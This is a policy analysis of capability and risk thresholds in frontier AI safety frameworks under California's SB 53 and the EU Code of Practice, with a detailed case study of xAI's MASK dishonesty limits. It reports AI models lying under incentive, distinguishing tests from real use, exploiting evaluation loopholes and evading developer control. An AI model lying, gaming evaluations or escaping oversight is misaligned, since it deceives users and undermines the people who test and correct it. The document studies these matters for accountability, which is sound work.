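# Numeric and descriptive risk thresholds in the safety frameworks written for California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

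## What SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to say about thresholds

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents, commonly called frameworks, that explain how they assess and manage the models' most serious risks. At the core of a framework are capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the developer says risk rises and stronger safeguards are due. A threshold can be numeric, set as a value on a named test, or descriptive, written in words that require someone's judgement to apply.

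Companies at first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but two sets of rules now shape what the frameworks contain. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces it to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. In the European Union, the AI Act governs the same kind of model, and many developers meet its duties through a Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. SB 53 and the Code set the minimum that a developer must write about a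 threshold, and therefore the minimum that outsiders can check.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. SB 53 defines the term more exactly, starting with a "foundation model", which is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that helps a student with chemistry may also help someone else make a weapon, and developers often learn how strong such an ability is only by testing for it.

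Capability thresholds let a developer decide, before testing a model, what it will do about the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argues that people who name an unacceptable level of risk have to decide how much risk they will accept, and that definite tiers then trigger stronger precautions and simplify the rest of risk management. It defines tiers by expected harm, but frameworks mostly use capability, probably because a developer can test what a model does before release, whereas harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and what they want.

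Both sets of rules also contain a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition is in section 22757.11(i) of the Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the bill's full text. Only a "large frontier developer" must publish a framework. This is a developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

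The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as computing power.

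These compute thresholds determine which developers must follow the rules, not how dangerous a model is. A developer can count or plan operations before it knows what the finished model can do, and a model may exceed 10^26 operations and still be no use to someone planning a poisoning. A model below the threshold can also be dangerous. California's legislature noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

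Section 22757.14 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers, which include the compute threshold. The department must weigh "external verifiability" and prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The law gives no parallel instruction for the thresholds inside a framework, so a capability threshold may not be externally verifiable.

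### SB 53: a threshold, with no number and no method

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. One of these, in section 22757.12(a)(2), is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to determine whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers.

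The clause leaves nearly everything to the developer. It contains no score, list of tests, minimum number of tiers or rule on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company chooses them. On a plain reading, the developer must still state its thresholds and describe how it assesses models against them, though a sentence such as "our safety team reviews the evaluation results and decides" might be enough to describe the assessment. Neighbouring items in the list also require the developer to describe how it applies mitigations based on these assessments, how it reviews both when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess the risk.

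Only one provision of SB 53 could lead to a common method for writing and testing thresholds. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If a standards body settled on a method, developers would have to say what they do about it. The provision would put little pressure on them to adopt that method, though, because it only requires them to describe their approach.

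The term "catastrophic risk" does contain numbers, and a newcomer can easily take them for the threshold. Section 22757.11(c) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

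- it provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts with no meaningful human oversight, and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures of fifty people and a billion dollars in the statutory definition measure the size of a harm, not a model's performance on a test, and the definition sets no figure for how probable the harm must be. To apply the definition to a test result, the developer must initially judge whether the result reflects a real ability, whether that ability "could pose" the risk, and whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

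The definition's limits also affect what a threshold has to cover. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes a human hacker much more effective seems to fall outside that part of the definition, however large the damage. Risk from a model's output does not count if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline is therefore what a person could find without a foundation model, and it does not help a developer that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer.

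SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the thresholds in its published framework or face civil penalties. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not prevent a company from raising a threshold that its next model is about to cross, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

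SB 53 also does not explicitly require developers to disclose that a model has reached a risk threshold, though that duty can be inferred from its other requirements. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the report as covering "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained", but those words are not in the enacted section. A fair summary of the results would normally disclose that a model had reached a threshold, and a developer that hid this would run into the statute's ban on misleading statements.

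### The Code of Practice: tiers that are "measurable"

The EU Code goes into more detail about what a threshold contains. It calls each step on the scale a "systemic risk tier", and a model that enters a tier has crossed a capability threshold. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Appendix 1.2 of the chapter lists its essential characteristics, which come from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. These characteristics don't include a death toll or sum of money. Signatories must also address four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour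 of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

SB 53's definition has no counterpart to the EU Code's manipulation category. The Code's cyber category is also wider, since it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This covers a human hacker using a capable AI assistant, a case the California wording appears to miss.

Measure 4.1 deals with the tiers themselves. For each risk, a signatory must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" that meet these conditions:

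- the signatory defines them in terms of model capabilities, and may add the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates or "other suitable metrics";
- they "are measurable";
- at least one of them is a tier that the model has not yet reached.

A signatory must use tiers for the four named risks, but may use a different criterion for any other risk that tiers do not suit.

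The EU Code requires developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. A developer whose best model reaches its top tier must therefore define a higher one. SB 53 has no similar requirement, so a California framework could in principle contain only a single threshold that the company's models passed long ago.

The signatory must then describe and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must apply them with a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation (testing that fails to bring out the most a model can do) and safeguards that attackers get around. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

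Companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but sees some compensation in the requirement that providers define the tiers beforehand, which stops them from freely adjusting their tolerance just before a deployment decision. The requirement does limit late changes, but it protects more against unrecorded ones, because a signatory can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before placing the model on the market, and Measure 1.3 allows updates at any time if a changelog describes how and why the framework changed.

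Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk clauses", under which a developer might change its safety approach because rivals have deployed increasingly capable and potentially unsafe models. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to keep application of the Code coherent. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office stressed that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

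### The duty to forecast the next tier

Measure 1.1 adds a duty with no equivalent in California. For each risk that has tiers, the signatory must estimate in its framework when it reasonably expects to have a model in a higher tier than any of its current models has reached. For example, a developer whose strongest model is in the second of three cyber tiers must estimate when it expects to have a model in the third. The estimate can be a range of months or a probability distribution instead of a single date.

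Signatories must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates they produce with other providers. Measure 3.5 also commits them to best efforts to collect relevant information after release, when real use may reveal abilities that testing missed.

Readers can compare a forecast of this kind with the company's later announcements. If a company predicted that it would reach the next tier in two years, and its new model scores close to that tier after six months, then either the forecast was poor or the threshold for the tier has changed, and the company should be able to say which. This comparison is less reliable when the tier is defined by a word like "substantial", because the developer can keep its forecast accurate by interpreting the word more strictly later. This can happen without bad faith, since people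 who apply a vague standard to a model they know well may change their interpretation without noticing.

### Who has agreed to this, and who sees the result

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance until European standards come into effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. For signatories, the European Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by 24 August the AI Office had sent formal requests to leading laboratories, as the lawyer Tim Wright (2026) notes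 in *AI Round-Up*.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, so Measure 4.1 is not a commitment for Meta. The list doesn't show how many companies must define measurable tiers because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter. By contrast, no company within SB 53's definitions can opt out of its threshold clause.

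The two regimes also differ over who can read the framework. Under Measure 1.4 of the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish only a summarised version, with removals to protect their safeguards and sensitive commercial information, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A signatory whose models all qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model need not publish a summary. The tiers, the justification for them and the forecast all belong in the full document, but Measure 10.2 does not guarantee that the summary will include any of them.

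California requires the developer to publish its framework. The developer may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For a company under both regimes, the public California document may therefore be fuller than the European summary, even though California requires less about thresholds. Outsiders can see a developer's forecast of its next tier only if the company chooses to publish it.

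### What "measurable" could mean

SB 53 refers only to "thresholds", while the Code refers to "measurable" thresholds, a difference that could matter a great deal. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate", "state of the art" and "reproducibility", but not "measurable".

Signatories accept in the chapter's ninth recital that they will interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and together with any AI Office guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how this works for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose, taking into account proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has some practical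 effect. The same steps can be applied to Measure 4.1, where they favour some readings over others.

The surrounding text counts against the strictest reading of "measurable", under which a tier must be a numeric value on a named test. Ordinary usage lends that reading some support, since measuring usually yields a quantity. But Measure 3.4 allows signatories to express risk estimates in forms that are "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", with "moderate" and "critical" as examples of a qualitative score, and the Code does not use the word "quantitative" for tiers. Measure 4.1 also lets a tier incorporate risk estimates, and groups these with "other suitable metrics", so a verbal rating can evidently form part of a measurable tier. Because the four named risks must have tiers, the strict reading would also require every signatory to put a number on loss of control and on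 manipulation, even if no trustworthy test existed.

On the broadest reading, "measurable" might cover any description that experts could judge. This is hard to square with *effet utile*, since almost every tier would meet the condition and the word would have almost no effect. Other duties in the chapter also require a stricter reading. A safety margin makes sense only if developers can tell, at least roughly, how close a model is to the tier, and a forecast must refer to an event that people would recognise when it happened.

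The best-fitting reading is an intermediate one, in which a developer may describe a tier in words if it also specifies which tests evaluators will use to find out whether a model has reached the tier and what rule they will use to decide from the results. This makes the tier a mixed threshold, a description whose application depends partly on test scores. The glossary's entry on reproducibility, which concerns whether other researchers can get consistent results from the same evaluation, supports this reading. Proportionality would support it too, because it allows for risks whose testing methods are still immature.

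The templates that circulate among developers are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework that draws mainly on the Code's chapter and secondarily on SB 53, and includes a section for risk tiers. An earlier METR template describes a sample cyber tier in words, beginning "An AI model that can autonomously execute cyberattacks", and puts the evaluations in a separate part. METR states that the Code does not prescribe this language, and that the later template is not a recommendation and may not be fully compliant.

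Even the middle reading does not specify who must be able to do the measuring, and Measure 4.1 does not require that the public be able to. A tier would count as measurable on any of these readings if the developer could apply it with private tests and the AI Office could follow it from the unredacted framework. A reader of the published summary might still see only the tier's description and a statement that the model has not reached it.

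## Six questions to ask of a published threshold

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so it can matter legally whether a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. Someone outside the company usually has only the published wording to start from. Six questions help that reader find out how much of a threshold anyone else could check:

1. What ability does the threshold concern? It should be something that a model can do, or help a person do, such as breaking into a company's network. If a developer publishes a score without naming the ability behind it, outsiders can repeat the test but can't judge whether it is a good stand-in for the danger.
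2. Which test will the developer use? It might be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method), an exercise in which experts probe the model, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. A developer that names no test can answer any outside result by pointing to a different test.
3. What value on the test counts as a crossing? Without one, an outsider can produce a result but has nothing to compare it with.
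4. What is the baseline? Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with a stated alternative. The same model may add a great deal for someone who would otherwise have only a textbook, and very little for someone who already has a good search engine. Benchmark scores can need a baseline too, such as the score of human experts.
5. Under what conditions does the test take place? The reader needs to know the model version, the tools it can use, whether its safeguards are on, and how much effort the testers put into elicitation. Low scores are especially hard to interpret without this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to guide, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous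 ability.
6. Who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and by what rule? The rule might be that any score above the value counts, or that the company will assume a crossing unless tests rule it out. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Where a company has no rule, it can accept an outsider's result in full and still conclude that the model is below the threshold.

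### Numeric, descriptive and mixed thresholds

The answers about the test, the value and the decision show whether a threshold is numeric, descriptive or mixed. The developer supplies both a test and a value for a numeric threshold, but neither for a descriptive one, which it leaves to judgement. For a mixed threshold, the people judging also use test scores, which the developer may or may not publish.

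A threshold is still descriptive if it gives a number for the deaths the developer fears but describes the dangerous ability only in words. A threshold that looks descriptive may be mixed in practice, with tests and cut-off scores that the developer puts in a model card (the report that accompanies a new model) or keeps private.

An answer in a model card is less useful than the same answer in a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored frameworks but not model cards, partly because a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a card may record only what the company did once. A cut-off score in a card shows how the company judged that model, but a reader can't assume the company will judge the next one the same way.

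### Two invented thresholds

Here is an invented threshold that passes all six questions:

> A model reaches Cyber Tier 2 when it can break into a small company's network without human help. We treat a model as having this ability once it completes 12 of the 40 tasks in version 1 of the public Breakwater test, the median score of professional security testers who worked for a day without AI. We test the most capable version of each model with its refusals removed, and give it a command line, internet access and ten attempts at each task. Within five days of any such result, our head of safety must declare that the model has reached the tier, and no one may overrule the declaration.

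This numeric threshold concerns the ability to break into a small network. The test is Breakwater, the value is 12 tasks, and the baseline is a professional working without AI. The company also gives the model version, safeguards, tools and number of attempts, and names a person who has no discretion over the result.

An outside researcher could use the threshold even with imperfect access. Suppose the researcher tests the public model, with its refusals on, and it completes 15 tasks. That is good evidence that the model is over the threshold, because the company's own test conditions are more favourable to the model. If it completes 8, the researcher has learned little, since the model might do much better with its refusals removed.

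A threshold that passes the six questions can be checked, but it may still be badly chosen. The tasks might resemble real networks poorly, or 12 might be far too many. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that a company could score well in their assessment for defining its thresholds, even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

This invented threshold fails four of the questions:

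> A model reaches Bio Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, compared with internet search alone. Our safety board decides this based on all relevant evidence.

The company's threshold is descriptive. The company names an ability (helping a novice to make a known weapon) and a baseline (internet search), but gives no test, value or conditions. It also names a board but gives the board no rule for deciding, so the threshold fails the question about the decision as well.

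Suppose a university runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. The task is completed by 30% of those with internet search alone and 45% of those who also have the model. The trial is large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The university and the company could agree on every detail of the trial and still disagree about whether an extra 15 percentage points is "meaningful", and the company's board would decide.

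The university can't establish a crossing here because the threshold gives no value. If the company had written "raises a novice's success rate by at least 10 percentage points", the trial would be strong evidence of a crossing, even though the company had named no test. The company could still object that the task was a poor substitute or the conditions unrealistic, but other experts could assess those arguments about method. Without a decision rule, the university could show that the model has the ability but not that the company must act on it.

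The company could make this a mixed threshold by adding that a model scoring below 60% on its laboratory-protocol questions has not reached the tier. If it published the questions, outsiders could check a claim that a model was below the tier. The board would still have to decide whether a model scoring above 60% had reached it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Both invented examples are capability thresholds. A risk threshold is instead a limit on harm itself, and gives the probability of the harm, its size or, most usefully, both. For example, regulators in the United States and Europe expect the maker of a large airliner to show that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. The maker estimates this probability from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways failures could combine,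 and the regulator can check each step.

AI developers have no comparable record of failure rates. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. To turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, a company would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them and how often the safeguards would fail.

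The SaferAI researchers want each company to state a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and to derive its other thresholds from that. In their scheme, which follows earlier work by Campos and colleagues, the company pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if novices using the model reach a certain success rate, then attempts to get past the safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. The company must also show by risk modelling that this pairing keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it never states a tolerance, outsiders have to infer one from its safeguards and can't easily tell when the company has relaxed it.

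None of the 12 companies in the study stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and xAI used more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion, but neither gave a numeric probability it would accept. Like the figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, these numbers describe the size of a harm, not a score that a model could reach.

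### What surveys of real frameworks found

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Several groups that have compared such frameworks agree that few thresholds have a published number.

The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 12 frameworks then public on nine elements, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, and quotes the relevant passages. METR found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 frameworks: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. METR recorded whether a framework had thresholds, but not whether anyone could check them. Its count includes Magic, which called its own capability levels "illustrative" and promised detailed tests later.

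Magic and xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. They were also the only two of the nine developers that METR did not list as intending to elicit their models' full capabilities, so their frameworks gave readers the least assurance that a low score meant a weak model.

Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing. This is a reasonable argument against tying a threshold to a single test, because tests go out of date, but a weaker one for omitting the decision rule, which can stay the same when the tests change.

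Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0 and 100% on each criterion. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, using phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what would count as meaningful. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI scored highest on thresholds described in words, with 50% each. OpenAI also earned credit for a number in one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This gives a value and a baseline, but someone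 still has to judge which improvements count as generational.

These percentages depend on the judgement of the researchers, who call their standard aspirational for such a young field. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. Five of them had published frameworks, and the institute described the thresholds as typically "qualitative, vague, or not tied to measurable risk". The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The same five had frameworks, and thresholds were still "rarely quantitative".

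xAI was an exception, since it published numeric thresholds, but the 2026 reviewers considered them "effectively non-binding" because xAI had no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about deployment. In terms of the six questions, xAI had supplied tests and values but no decision rule.

The institute found no public framework for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, so readers have no threshold to question. Mistral has signed the EU Code, which shows that signing does not guarantee a public framework.

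Agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it may look. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers decided the grades. The December 2025 surveys also covered largely the same documents, and companies have since replaced several of those documents. The table lists the versions in the two indexes and how the later versions set thresholds.

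| Developer | Version in the December 2025 index | Version in the July 2026 index | How the version in the 2026 index sets thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, and Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026 | In words, with some numbers for automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Unchanged | In words, apart from the figure for AI self-improvement |
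| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | In words throughout |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Benchmark results for some cyber risks, staged tests for loss of control, no values for chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework of August 2025 | Unchanged | Numbers for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control |

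METR's survey covered the same versions for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the December index. Stelling and colleagues also scored Anthropic's version 2.2, and note that Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after they had finished. Their scores for Anthropic therefore apply to a policy no longer in force. For OpenAI and xAI, the texts the December index covered were still current on 3 June 2026, the July index's evidence cutoff.

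Anthropic's row has two documents because the company keeps two sets of thresholds. SaferAI's researchers scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive than the compliance framework that Anthropic first published in December 2025. But by the time of the July 2026 index, only the compliance framework had thresholds for cyber offence, so a reader of the better-known policy would not have found them.

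## Thresholds stated as test scores

Numeric thresholds on public tests are the easiest for outsiders to check, since anyone who can query the model can run the test and compare the result with the threshold. Among the large developers, xAI, which makes the Grok models, relied on such thresholds most in 2025. It set two limits, released a model six days later that missed one of them, and in June 2026 replaced both with a general judgement about risk.

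### The limits in xAI's frameworks

xAI's first numbers were only examples. In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous ability and wrote each limit as "X%", followed by a sample figure. The samples included 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory skills, 65% on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and 30% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. For loss of control, the sample limit was lying on fewer than 50% of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

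The finished Risk Management Framework followed on 20 August. In it xAI (2025) still named most of the ability tests, but set no limits on them. It set two limits of another kind, which it called "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system:

- the model's dishonesty rate on MASK must be less than 1 in 2;
- the model must answer less than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set of biology and chemistry queries, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

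xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with SB 53. It was largely a reworked copy of the August text and kept both limits, but xAI replaced its own figures for the scale of potential harm with those in SB 53. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and does not mention MASK. It refers to "risk tiers" for each category of risk but does not list them.

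| Version | Limit on MASK dishonesty | Limit on answers to restricted questions | What xAI wrote about missing a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft, February 2025 | Under 50%, as an example | None | Safeguards are adequate only within the limits, but benefits may outweigh the risk on one benchmark |
| August 2025 | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 20 | The limits are criteria for deployment, but benefits may outweigh the risk on one benchmark |
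| December 2025 | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 20 | The same, with a review of benchmark results before deployment |
| June 2026 | None | None | xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable |

The MASK rate measures a tendency and the other rate measures how well the safeguards hold, so neither limit was strictly a capability threshold. SB 53's clause is about whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI's numbers did not cover this even in 2025, because the tests of virology and hacking ability had no values attached.

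Failing a threshold also had weak consequences. The August and December texts both allow that, for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so xAI could still release a model that failed a "criterion for deployment". xAI's example is giving trusted parties a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use because it helps defenders more than attackers. The example is sensible, but xAI did not limit the exception to it, name who decides, or promise to announce when it had used the exception. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to this gap.

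The June 2026 text has a firmer consequence but no stated limit that would trigger it. xAI commits to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and says that the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU Code, and the AI Office may hold tiers under the Code that the public document omits. The June text gives no reason for dropping the limits, though xAI could have published SB 53's required justification in another document.

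The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index credited xAI with numeric thresholds that the company withdrew 27 days after the index's evidence cutoff. The index listed xAI's August 2025 framework as current, although by the cutoff xAI had published its December framework, which had the same limits. Among the other developers in the index, only Meta ties any threshold to benchmark results.

### What MASK measures

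MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It separates honesty from accuracy: a model that holds a false belief and repeats it is wrong but not lying, while a model that knows the answer and gives a different one is lying. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, and records its answer.
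2. In a separate conversation without the incentive, the tester asks what the model believes.
3. The tester checks whether the answer contradicts the belief.

In an invented example, the instructions in the first conversation tell the model to close sales for a phone shop, and a customer asks whether a certain phone would survive a swim. In the second conversation, the tester asks whether that phone is waterproof. If the model says yes to the customer and no to the tester, it has lied.

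The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. xAI calculates honesty as one minus this rate, so the honesty score includes questions that the model evades or has no consistent belief about. A model could lie under pressure on 45% of the questions, evade the other 55%, and still meet xAI's limit.

### The results xAI published

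xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (26 August 2025) reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model aimed at programmers, six days after the company's framework set a limit of 1 in 2. xAI noted that the rate was higher than that of Grok 4, its flagship at the time, but did not mention the limit or claim the exception for benefits. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework had no exemption for coding models, but no law made it binding at the time, as SB 53 took effect four months later.

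Grok 4 Fast came out the next month, and whether it passed depends on which setting counts. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for its cloud customers, gives a rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model a low risk for loss of control. xAI's framework did not specify a setting, but it made the limit a criterion for "system deployment". The limit therefore seems to apply to every setting xAI deploys, in which case the mode without reasoning failed.

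The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 was the first of these to appear while SB 53 was in force. The model scored 27%, a clear pass, down from 43% for Grok 4. That result covers only one mode. xAI also offers Grok 4.20 as a team of cooperating agents, and it reported no MASK result for that mode because the test replaces the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and so interferes with what each agent has been told to do. The explanation is plausible, but xAI still deployed a system that it never tested against its own criterion. xAI also used a "modified version" of MASK without describing the modifications.

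xAI then changed the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published two weeks after the new framework took effect, the company reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on what it called MASK-Rectified, and described the figure as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rectified version no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for this. A model that speaks as a salesman because its instructions cast it as one may not be deceiving anybody. But scenarios that cast the model in a role are a large part of how MASK applies pressure, so the exemption could remove many of the lies the test was built to catch. Nobody can tell from the cards how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from the model and how much from the scoring, because xAI did not report any one model on both versions.

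xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) puts the next model at 1.90% on the same test, nearly three times the rate of Grok 4.5 and still tiny. A more puzzling claim concerns biology and chemistry. xAI writes there that Grok 4.6 scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and cites the June framework (the FAIF) as the document that defines those thresholds. The June framework contains no such values. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the VCT, where xAI's own draft of 2025 put the average expert virologist at 22.1%, so if there is an unpublished limit on that test alone, it must be more than three times the expert score.

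xAI's model cards contain almost no information about the second limit of 2025, on restricted questions. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, which would be true of a model that answered 1% of them and arguably of one that answered 6%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the two versions of that model answered 7% and 5% of harmful requests, but these figures come from a different internal set, which covers everything that xAI's safety policy forbids, so they don't show whether either version breached the limit. Although the limit had a number and a named test, only xAI could run the test.

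### Checking a score from outside

MASK is public, so for the first limit an outsider didn't have to wait for xAI. The tester puts the MASK questions to the released model, grades the answers and works out the share of lies, p. The next step is to ask how far chance could have moved that share. For n questions, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

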